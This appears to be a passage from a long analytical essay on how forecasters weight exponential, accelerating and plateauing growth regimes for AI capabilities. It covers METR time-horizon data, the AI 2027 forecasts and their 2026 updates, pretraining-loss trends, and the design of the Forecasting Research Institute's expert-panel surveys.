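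Ordinary least squares suits data whose points are about equally uncertain. In METR's original data, the 95% interval for the first GPT-4 ran from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes, and the one for GPT-5.1 Codex Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes. The second interval is about 42 times as wide in minutes, but the two are nearly equally wide in doublings, at 2.0 and 2.3, so the logarithmic scale suits these errors better.

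The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, which means typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. But the newest horizons were uncertain by an hour or more in each direction, so a curve that passes within five minutes of them is probably fitting noise. The comparison also favors the S-curve because METR didn't choose its curve to minimize errors in minutes, and the paper acknowledges that this makes the comparison unfair.

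### What happened after the predicted inflection

An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection, which Ge and colleagues' fit places in June 2025. The models released on either side of that date, o3 and Grok 4, had time horizons of roughly 100 minutes, so the fitted curve's ceiling must be around three to four hours. METR had already published a higher estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, of 4 hours 49 minutes, in December 2025, but Ge and colleagues' data stopped one model earlier. That estimate alone didn't refute the fitted ceiling, because its confidence interval extended down to 110 minutes.

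METR then released a revision, Time Horizon 1.1, in early 2026, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The revision left the estimated doubling time since 2019 at 196 days, but shortened it from 165 to 131 days for models since 2023 and from 109 to 89 days for models since 2024. Some of the apparent speed-up therefore came from the new tasks, which lowered the time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Both sets of tasks showed faster growth in recent years, whereas growth on an S-curve slows after the inflection point.

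Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February, with an estimate of about 12 hours. Alexander Barry's March 2026 analysis for METR shows how uncertain that estimate is. Leaving out publicly available tasks lowers it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Capping all task lengths at eight hours lowers it by 10% to 15%, and correcting for noise in the task lengths might lower it by about 30%, with a possible range of 0% to 60%. Passing every task under 15 minutes would actually have lowered the estimate to 9 hours, because failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve and so raise the estimate. But even the estimate from private tasks alone is about twice the implied ceiling. On a trend that doubles every 89 days, going from 7 hours to 12 takes only about two months.

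In May 2026 METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks don't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated how long the others would take. The result is still evidence against a plateau at a low level, but it can't distinguish exponential from accelerating growth.

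The earlier arithmetic shows roughly how far these two readings should move the weights. Extending Opus 4.5's 320 minutes at 89 days per doubling gives about 9 hours for early February and 15 hours for April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If we assume an error of one doubling, a reading of 12 hours is about five times as probable under this exponential as under a plateau at three and a half hours, and a reading of at least 16 hours is about 30 times as probable. Multiplying the two ratios gives 150, but the true figure is lower because both models attempted the same tasks.

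The two readings are strong evidence against one particular plateau. Suppose a forecaster had given saturation 20%, split equally among ceilings of 3.5, 35, 350 and 3,500 hours. The readings nearly eliminate the first ceiling, halve the weight of the second and leave the others almost unchanged, so the total for saturation falls only to about 13%. METR rejects an S-curve because growth in the horizon has shown no sign of slowing and a fit this early can't locate the ceiling. Those reasons justify leaving the ceiling open, but they don't justify giving saturation zero weight.

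The version of Ge and colleagues' model with separate base and reasoning ability has to be tested on later data, because it tracks METR's long-run exponential until about July 2026 and levels off only after that. The spring readings were above both forecasts. METR's 207-day doubling, extended from o3, gives less than seven hours for May 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update with longer and more open-ended tasks, reported a November reading of about a working week, which shows no plateau at the level the model implies.

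Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that progress was weaker on work that calls for judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI could therefore plateau in judgment while improving exponentially on tasks that a computer can check.

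A milder forecast of a slowdown also looks doubtful so far. The early 2026 forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the doubling time would lengthen from about 3.5 months back to seven during 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, took up a large share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so fast. In November 2026 the reported doubling time was still about 3.6 months, though the forecast allowed until the end of 2027 for the full return to seven. Commenters noticed that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon lay on a straight line through those of o3 and GPT-5.2, while its 50% horizon jumped, and they suspected noise in the 50% figure.

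### What a tenfold jump means at different lengths

These tests all assume that equal ratios of task length are equal steps in progress. That assumption fails between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, where Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as they get longer, so a tenfold increase in horizon takes less improvement there than elsewhere. An AI with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely to succeed at tasks of any given length than one with a 4-minute horizon, although the chart shows them almost two doublings apart.

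Horizons can grow quickly in this flat range, and many models of the GPT-4 era were in it just before the trend appears to speed up. Nguyen and Fithian's results indicate that the flat range alone can't explain the speed-up. They also estimated each AI's ability directly, without converting it into task length, and after rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's method assumes a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of task length, so in practice its chart comes close to plotting ability. Nguyen and Fithian say explicitly that they don't challenge the exponential trend.

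Fithian and Nguyen's analysis is less reassuring for longer tasks, because difficulty may not keep rising evenly beyond about a day of work. Steady improvement would look like acceleration if the rise in difficulty slowed again, and like a slowdown if it steepened. They suggest publishing the relation between time and difficulty alongside the horizons, so that readers can tell a change in that relation from a real change in progress.

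### Evidence of acceleration from other measures

Measures that don't convert ability into hours provide a partial check. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores, has no natural unit, so a straight line on it means steady growth only as its statistical model defines it. In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer described the index's frontier as two straight segments, with the slope roughly doubling in mid-to-late 2024.

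Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates the acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, but notes that companies also began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer within the same few months. One of its four metrics, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That benchmark gives models five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The acceleration may therefore be strongest on the kinds of task that companies train for. Those tasks are also common in METR's suite and in many benchmarks, so agreement between Epoch's capabilities index and METR's time horizon is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent measures would be.

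Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures in November 2026 and argued for using them as a shared safety measure (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026) analyzed the results for 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. It found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

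Loss and capability can change independently. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that this happens because loss doesn't measure anything that reinforcement learning adds.

The loss figures also bear on Ge and colleagues' claim that base models had stalled while reasoning sustained the trend. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onward. The flat period supports the claim, but the later improvement shows that the stall was temporary, at least at OpenAI. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, interprets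 the figures the same way. An S-curve fitted to base ability in 2025 would therefore have wrongly predicted a lasting plateau.

It is less clear that the break in 2026 marks an accelerating regime. gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once, which would produce a steep but temporary drop. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape may be a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's held-out sample is small.

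The capability indexes don't show the break seen in the loss data. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation, published on December 5, that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs. A forecaster who applied a large Bayes factor for the loss data would therefore rely heavily on one company's curve.

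Evidence from Anthropic also suggests a possible cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, most of which Anthropic redacted from the published version. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarizes the assessment as finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence for that cause.

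nostalgebraist proposes another one. On the Epoch index, OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024 and Anthropic's about twofold in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's break could be the same gain from reinforcement learning arriving a year later.

A single gain from a new training method replaces one exponential with a faster one, whereas AI that speeds up its own development should keep shortening the doublings. The time horizon gives a crude test of which is happening. If each doubling took 8% less time than the last (d = 0.92, the AI Futures Project's median), and doublings from GPT-4o to Opus 4.5 averaged 89 days, those in 2026 should have averaged about 60 days. The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is closer to what a one-time speed-up would produce. But METR changed its tasks in between, and the newest horizons are uncertain by about a doubling.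 The comparison therefore supports only a modest shift of weight from accelerating growth to a faster exponential.

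## How forecasters choose the weights

Forecasters first give each regime a starting weight, which they can then adjust. The data distinguish the curves so poorly that these starting weights still determine much of the forecast. The research behind AI 2027 is the clearest example of forecasters stating their starting weights.

### The AI 2027 weights

In April 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic gave these probabilities for the growth of METR's time horizon:

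| Growth regime | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 45% | 50% |
| Superexponential | 45% | 40% |
| Subexponential | 10% | 10% |

The forecasters had an empirical and a conceptual reason for expecting acceleration. In METR's data, the length of tasks AI could complete doubled about every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, compared with every seven months since 2019. They noted that the faster rate rested on few data points and that a push to train models as agents might explain it. The conceptual reason was that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks. They weren't sure this would apply to AI, which had so far relied more on knowledge and less on general reasoning than people do.

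Neither reason explains why the weight should be 45% rather than 30% or 60%, and the forecasters give no separate argument for the 10% on a slowdown. The weights also cover only some of the factors that could change the trend. The forecasters modelled AI's help with research separately, and in the more detailed of their two models they halved the growth rate of compute from 2029 in every run. The 10% is therefore only part of the probability they gave to slower progress.

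That more detailed model, benchmarks-and-gaps, starts its time-horizon calculation once AI has matched the best people on RE-Bench. The median doubling time at that point was 3 months instead of 4.5, partly because growth might have accelerated by then. titotal noticed that the shorter doubling time applied to every run, so the exponential and subexponential runs, 55% of the total, included some acceleration when they should have had none.

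In May 2025, Lifland made the chance of acceleration rise with the horizon. As a result, the share of the simpler model's runs that accelerated from the outset fell from 45% to 25%, and that model's median moved later. The other model starts from a longer horizon, so the change brought its median forward by a month.

Neither forecaster treated the model output as final. Lifland's two models had medians of 2027 and 2028, but his overall forecast was 2030. Jurkovic's was 2028, a year later than both of his model medians. Three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch gave 2033. These overall forecasts allow for influences such as geopolitics but are not broken down by regime. Lifland explained in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that the dates in the AI 2027 story were instead close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began.

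### Objections to the stated reasons

With d at 0.9, going from one-month to two-month tasks takes about 60% as much progress as going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted that long tasks get easier in this way even for people. An amateur can finish a week-long programming job by following tutorials and copying code, but a year-long job takes someone with years of experience. The difference should matter even more for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of long tasks. titotal admitted having no experience of AI companies' work, but wanted difficulty to be measured rather than judged by impression.

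titotal also thought the recent speed-up was weak evidence. New training methods could have moved the trend onto a faster exponential, or given it a one-time boost, as METR itself had suggested. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Shrinking doublings are what acceleration would produce. However, Greenblatt had seen a case for much faster progress that year, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August, and concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps.

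In December 2025 the AI Futures Project agreed that the speed-up wasn't strong evidence. It had already withdrawn its argument about shrinking release delays, so little of the empirical case for acceleration was left. Lifland still concluded that acceleration should have had a weight of more than 45% from the start. He relied on conceptual arguments, mainly one that the April forecast had mentioned but not endorsed.

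### The argument from an unlimited horizon

Lifland makes this argument in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. The group thinks an AI much better than people at every coding task would have an infinite 80% horizon. If companies can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon has to reach infinity at a finite point. Exponential growth never does that, so growth must become faster than exponential at some point.

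The conclusion depends on how the AI's success rate changes with task length. The rate could rise as tasks get longer, fall but level off above 80%, or keep falling until it drops below 80%. Lifland gives the third possibility a substantially lower but not negligible probability, and finds it harder to say whether growth would accelerate in that case. He also counts a success only if the AI uses no more than a proportionate share of computing power and works as quickly as the median employee who does similar work.

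The case for acceleration depends partly on why AI fails at long tasks. If the tasks are too hard, a more capable AI will eventually manage them. But if AI fails through random slips, as in Ududec's model of tasks made of risky steps, and some slips can't be corrected, the horizon stays finite however rare the slips are. Halving the slip rate at regular intervals would then give ordinary exponential growth. It is hard to tell the two explanations apart with METR's data, because its long tasks are both harder than its short ones and made of more steps. The objection to acceleration is weaker if AI learns to notice and undo nearly all its mistakes.

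A horizon that eventually becomes infinite could still double at a steady rate until it was thousands of years long, and rise suddenly only after passing every threshold that matters to the forecast. Lifland accepts that this could happen but expects a less abrupt change.

Lifland bases his argument for earlier acceleration on the general skills that long tasks share, such as planning and noticing errors. A long task requires these skills repeatedly, so an AI that improves at them gets better at every part of it. A commenter asked how Lifland could know that tasks longer than 12 or 48 hours need no new kind of ability. METR had few tasks long enough to help answer that at the time, and Lifland describes the argument as a guide to intuition.

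### A distribution over d

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) dropped the three labels. The new model follows progress from automated coding to automated research taste, or skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. An AI whose research taste matches that of the best human researcher counts as a superhuman AI researcher, which can replace all of a company's human researchers. The model then continues to AI that is far better than humans at almost everything. The time horizon's growth regime matters mainly at the start, where it helps determine how much effective compute an automated coder requires.

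The group runs the model many times, each time sampling the doubling factor d and the other uncertain quantities. Lifland set the median of d at 0.92 rather than closer to the 0.7 that his estimates implied for very long tasks, because 0.7 matched the past poorly and looked too aggressive next to other extrapolations. When titotal fitted the group's accelerating curve to METR's data, each doubling took 8.4% less time than the last, which also puts d at about 0.92. This supports Lifland's median only mildly, since titotal's alternative curve fitted the data just as well.

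The old forecast allowed d to be only 0.9, 1 or 1.1. A distribution over d can include both mild acceleration (0.97) and strong acceleration (0.8), and new data can shift it gradually. Readers can also enter their own d on the group's website and see the resulting forecast.

The cost is that nobody has to state the weight on acceleration any more. It is the share of the distribution below 1, which must be more than half when the median is 0.92. How much more depends on the spread. Suppose that the logarithm of d follows a bell curve:

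| 80% interval for d (median 0.92) | Implied weight on acceleration |
|---|---|
| 0.70 to 1.21 | 65% |
| 0.80 to 1.06 | 77% |
| 0.87 to 0.97 | 98% |

These intervals are invented, but they show how a forecaster who would never write down "98% acceleration" could imply it by being slightly overconfident about d. The exponential regime also no longer gets its own weight, because a continuous distribution gives zero probability to d being exactly 1. Whether a run with d at 0.99 counts as continued growth depends on how the forecaster labels it. No value of d produces a plateau. Each run also keeps the same d throughout, so a trend that breaks once and then settles at a new rate has to come from other parts of the model.

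METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects to how heavily the forecast depends on d. It offers an 8-parameter model as an alternative to the AI Futures Model, which has 33. Having fewer parameters makes the judgments easier to find but not better founded.

In forecaster Peter Wildeford's time-horizon model, doublings can get easier or harder. According to the AI Futures Project, the model leaves out AI's help with research and changes in the growth of labor and compute. Its weight on easier doublings therefore has to cover causes that the AI Futures Model handles separately. A 45% weight on acceleration would mean different things in the two models, so readers can't compare such weights without checking what else each model includes.

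### Adjustments by judgment

Lifland and Kokotajlo each adjusted the model's output to produce their own forecasts. Lifland moved the median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly because the model probably contained mistakes he didn't know about. He had made the same kind of adjustment to the AI 2027 model, moving its forecast from December 2028 to 2030, and errors found later supported that change. He also thought a shortage of training data could slow progress in ways the model missed.

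Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the distribution in both directions. He put about 9% on a dramatic change by the end of 2026 and 6% on there still being no artificial general intelligence in 2050. He felt that an automated coder couldn't be more than five years away, and he had learned to trust such intuitions somewhat. He was unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current methods, but he took seriously the claims that AI learns little while it works and that it needs far more data than people do. He also had private information that suggested earlier dates.

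Kokotajlo preferred an accelerating horizon on theoretical grounds, but he leaned against reading the recent speed-up as the start of that acceleration. Other benchmarks had sped up too, and the argument about unlimited horizons doesn't apply to them. He thought the more likely cause was the rapid growth of reinforcement learning, which couldn't last, so he put the odds of a slowdown within a year or two at more than even. In a mixture, a temporary boost followed by a return to the older trend would be a separate regime, which a single d can't represent.

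### The updates of 2026

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their forecasts for the automated coder earlier. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved to mid-2030. They shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, because of METR's revised tasks and its results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he required for an automated coder. They also cited the commercial success of coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. They listed no change to d.

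In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also compared events with their own scenario, AI 2027, and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the path from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of spanning 2027. They later raised the figure to 75%. The stretched scenario still accelerates, so this method gives acceleration all the weight before any further correction.

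The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speedup. He assumed that the speedup minus 1 doubled every five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

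The evidence for the five-month doubling time was uneven. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. Correcting for one unusually strong model lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo raised it to five, partly out of respect for the views of Lifland and Greenblatt.

Each author gave a weight to each of the three methods, with the most going to uplift. Their overall forecasts, after further adjustments, were:

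| Automated coder | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The authors' forecasts differ by five months at the early end and forty years at the late end, so much of the disagreement is about how much weight slow progress deserves. Halstead thought the model too confident and cut its 70% chance of arrival by January 2030 to 60%. From August on, the forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows progress, so any weight on a slowdown caused by regulation has to be added separately.

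Kokotajlo was encouraged that his three methods gave similar dates, because he had chosen the inputs without working out the results. The update acknowledges that the authors may still have favored inputs that confirmed their views, and that Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before choosing his own inputs.

In November, METR's assessment of Anthropic prompted a much larger revision. The Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026) gives METR's estimate as a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions. METR guessed that AI's own work accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but stressed how uncertain this was.

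Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. When the group kept only the simulated runs that matched this speed-up, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Requiring the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well made the date later, because it implied slower growth between the two months. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and everyone in the group concluded that the milestone would probably come in 2027.

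Keeping only the matching runs amounts to applying Bayes' rule as if the 1.7 were known exactly. If METR's finding were instead five times as probable in the 4% of runs with a large speed-up as in the others (a Bayes factor of 5), the share of those runs would rise to 17%. A Bayes factor of 50 would raise it to 68%. Five seems easier to defend than 50, because the 1.7 has a range of 1.1 to 2.9 and its cause is a guess. But the group had other evidence, and it also thought the August model had been wrong, which would make the 4% a poor starting point.

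In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that forecasters had moved too quickly. METR had found that faster growth in training compute couldn't explain much of the speed-up, but Tadepalli thought compute for experiments was a likely cause. He also noted that METR's evidence covers only AI research. Someone who expects progress to plateau between automated AI research and AI that matches top experts in every field has no reason to lower the weight on that plateau.

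### Weights from the history of trends

A forecaster can also start from how long trends usually last. The AI Futures Project mentions a rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The rule follows from assuming that the present is a random moment in the trend's life. If the trend is a years old, then

P(unbroken for another t years) = a / (a + t)

When t equals a, the probability is one half. For METR's time horizon, the answer depends on when the trend began. The data start in 2019, nearly eight years ago, but the faster growth dates only from about 2024:

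| Years ahead | Unbroken, if the trend is 8 years old | Unbroken, if it is 3 years old | Unbroken, with a 15% chance of a break each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 60% | 72% |
| 4 | 67% | 43% | 52% |
| 8 | 50% | 27% | 27% |

The last column uses a base rate instead. METR's horizon has had about one clear change of slope in eight years, and OpenAI's pretraining loss has had one in nearly five. Two breaks in 13 years of data imply about a 15% chance of a break each year. The sample is tiny, and the breaks made both series famous, so the true rate for AI trends may be lower. In December 2025, Kokotajlo raised the idea of using a yearly chance like this to represent new paradigms, but didn't estimate it.

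None of these rules gives the direction of a break, but both breaks in the sample were upward. However, the AI Futures Project notes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off, so a forecaster who counts sectors instead of AI measures will put more weight on a plateau. If upward breaks are twice as likely as downward ones, a 15% yearly chance of a break gives weights of 85% for continuation, 10% for faster growth and 5% for slower growth one year ahead. Four years ahead, the weights are 52%, 32% and 16%. The weight on change should be larger for years further ahead, as it is here, but the original AI 2027 weights were the same for 2026 and 2040.

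Teams can also set weights by vote. In an older Epoch AI review of timeline models, staff members judged how much weight each model deserved, and the AI Futures Project weighted its three methods in a similar way. Voting keeps one person's intuition from deciding the result, but these votes assign weights to models rather than to growth regimes. None of the AI Futures Project's three methods has a curve that levels off short of the automated coder, so a plateau of that kind gets zero weight however the votes are divided.

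### Which weights data can check

The current doubling time is the easiest input to check, and most of the April revision came from it. The fast doubling reported in November 2026 counts against Kokotajlo's expectation of a slowdown, although his period of one to two years runs until the end of 2027. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that the figures he wrote in March 2025 for a continued trend were too low for the end of 2026. That counts against giving full weight to the old rate of growth, but the gap could reflect either a faster exponential or an accelerating curve.

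Telling a steady trend from an accelerating one means measuring d, which takes several doublings. If d is 0.92, the fifth doubling from now would take 72% as long as the first, a difference that noise in the measured horizons could easily hide. If the horizon starts at 40 hours, a working week, it would be 640 hours when the fifth doubling begins, and METR would need people to spend about four months on a single task to time it. In December 2025 Kokotajlo feared that the cost would make METR almost stop measuring horizons by 2027, just when the two trends should begin to diverge.

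Counting breaks across many technologies could give a much better base rate for broken trends than the one above, and the same collection could be used to test the rule about a trend's age. No such test is available before the event for the weight on an unlimited horizon, the height of any ceiling or the horizon an automated coder needs, and forecasters can change these judgments without new data. One commenter on the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues described his dates as between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After looking at his numbers more closely, he moved close to Lifland on the automated coder and added that his views weren't very stable on reflection.

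## Asking panels to weight named scenarios

A forecaster who doesn't trust one person's weights can average many people's. But few people have a view about a doubling factor, so surveys usually describe a few possible futures in words and ask how likely each one is. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and scores forecasts, does this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

### The panel and its first answers

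Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a panel of 339 experts who answer a survey every month. They include highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The first survey, in summer 2025, described three scenarios for the end of 2030:

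| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI handles about half of those that take an expert 8 hours | AI handles nearly all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better than AI |
| Research | Good literature reviews, but few new solutions to hard problems | Automated labs make quick but incremental advances | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
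| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | Prize-winning novels |
| Cars and robots | No car can drive everywhere, and robots load some dishwashers slowly | Cars go anywhere people can drive, and robots match people at simple chores | Cars are far safer than human drivers, and robots do chores faster than most people |

The scenarios concern what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. A capability counts only if using the AI costs no more than a suitable professional would earn in the same time, and the AI is typically at least as reliable as the professional.

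On average, the experts gave 28% to the slow scenario and 23% to the rapid one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. The institute reported means here because medians don't always add up to 100%.

The scenarios describe levels of ability at one date, so these figures are not weights on growth regimes. For software, if the 50% time horizon had kept doubling every 207 days from o3's 110 minutes, it would reach nearly 1,900 hours by the end of 2030. The slow scenario, handling half of all eight-hour jobs, corresponds to a 50% horizon of eight hours, only about two doublings above o3. The moderate scenario, handling nearly all five-day jobs, is stricter, but even an 80% horizon of 40 hours would require doubling only about every ten months. Both scenarios therefore imply growth well below the old trend. Someone who expects that trend to continue should lean toward "rapid" on software, but might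 still choose "moderate" because the scenarios also cover robots.

Murphy and colleagues summarized the slow scenario as a plateau close to current abilities, so readers may take the 28% as the weight on a plateau. But the scenario included several things that AI couldn't do reliably in 2025. The time horizon METR measured in November 2026, about a working week, is already beyond the scenario's software level, assuming that freelance jobs are about as hard for AI as METR's tasks.

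### Vote shares and probabilities

Survey respondents estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the general level of AI progress. The institute plans to find the actual percentages by polling the panel that December. Respondents were not directly asked how likely each scenario was.

Yarrow (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected that a forecast of a vote share isn't a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

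Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it even if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is

0.20 × 85% + 0.80 × 10% = 25%

But the most likely share is 10%, because she thinks rapid progress probably won't happen. She could reasonably answer 10% or 25%, or 20% if she misread the question as asking for her own probability. The best answer also depends on the scoring, since 25% scores best under a squared-error penalty and 10% under an absolute-error penalty.

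The same arithmetic can be run backward, to find the probability of rapid progress that would lead someone to expect a 23% share:

| Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Probability behind an expected share of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 85% | 10% | 17% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The panel didn't supply the first two columns, so nobody can make this conversion for the real answers. Some panelists may also have misunderstood the question. One of them commented under Yarrow's post that he thought it asked for the chance that a scenario would get the most votes.

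Yarrow's other objection was that the lowest option was "slow". Yarrow thought even that scenario was close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can do, and wanted the lowest option to describe near-stagnation. Someone who expected stagnation could only choose "slow".

One of the report's authors, replying in a personal capacity, said that "best matching" already covers progress slower than the slow scenario or faster than the rapid one, and that the panelists could be trusted to understand this. More scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, and other questions covered the extremes. The author added that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already been achieved. Asking about the panel's later verdict also gives the institute an outcome to score forecasts against, so it can reward accuracy.

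The author agreed that the report should have kept the words "best matching". By early December 2025, after titotal had also pressed the point about vote shares, the institute had reworded the result to describe the 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expected to choose "rapid". The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of a later survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, likewise refers to the scenario that would "most closely match" the world.

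The reply deals with the worry that the options leave something out, because "best matching" assigns every future to some scenario and so lets the weights add up to 1. It helps less with a forecast of when AI will reach a high threshold. "Slow" then combines a plateau that never reaches the threshold with slow growth that gets there decades later, and the 28% given to "slow" can't be divided between them.

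### How views had moved by June 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey repeated an earlier question, from the first survey, about AI's impact by 2040, on a scale where electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Individual answers moved in both directions, with 15% of participants going up by more than one level and 11% going down by more than one. The remaining three quarters or so moved by one level or less.

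The post gives no new averages for the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. It does include a better-worded question about AGI, in which experts were asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The question still relies on the panel's verdict, but the answer is a real probability. The median expert gave 80%, and a median date of 2050 if it happens.

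That date leaves out the other 20%. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is around 2057 if we interpolate between the experts' median and their 75% date of 2065. Combining medians from different people is only approximate, but it shows how a headline date can omit the chance that AGI never arrives.

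The survey also asked about METR's time horizon. The median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster chose 2028. On May 8, near the end of the survey, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Reaching eight hours would take less than one and a half more doublings, or about nine months even at the old pace of one doubling every 207 days. The median expert was therefore forecasting a sharp slowdown, perhaps without meaning to. The panel had also been too cautious a few months earlier. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a new model soon reached the score the median expert had forecast for 2030 on a hard coding benchmark.

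The time-horizon forecast is hard to reconcile with the first survey, in which experts gave 72% to the moderate and rapid scenarios together. Even in the moderate scenario, AI does nearly all five-day software jobs by the end of 2030. The two surveys were nine months apart and used different tasks, and a panelist could choose "moderate" for reasons unrelated to software. But offering two demanding scenarios and only one modest one may also have drawn probability toward the demanding ones.

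### How the list of options changes the weights

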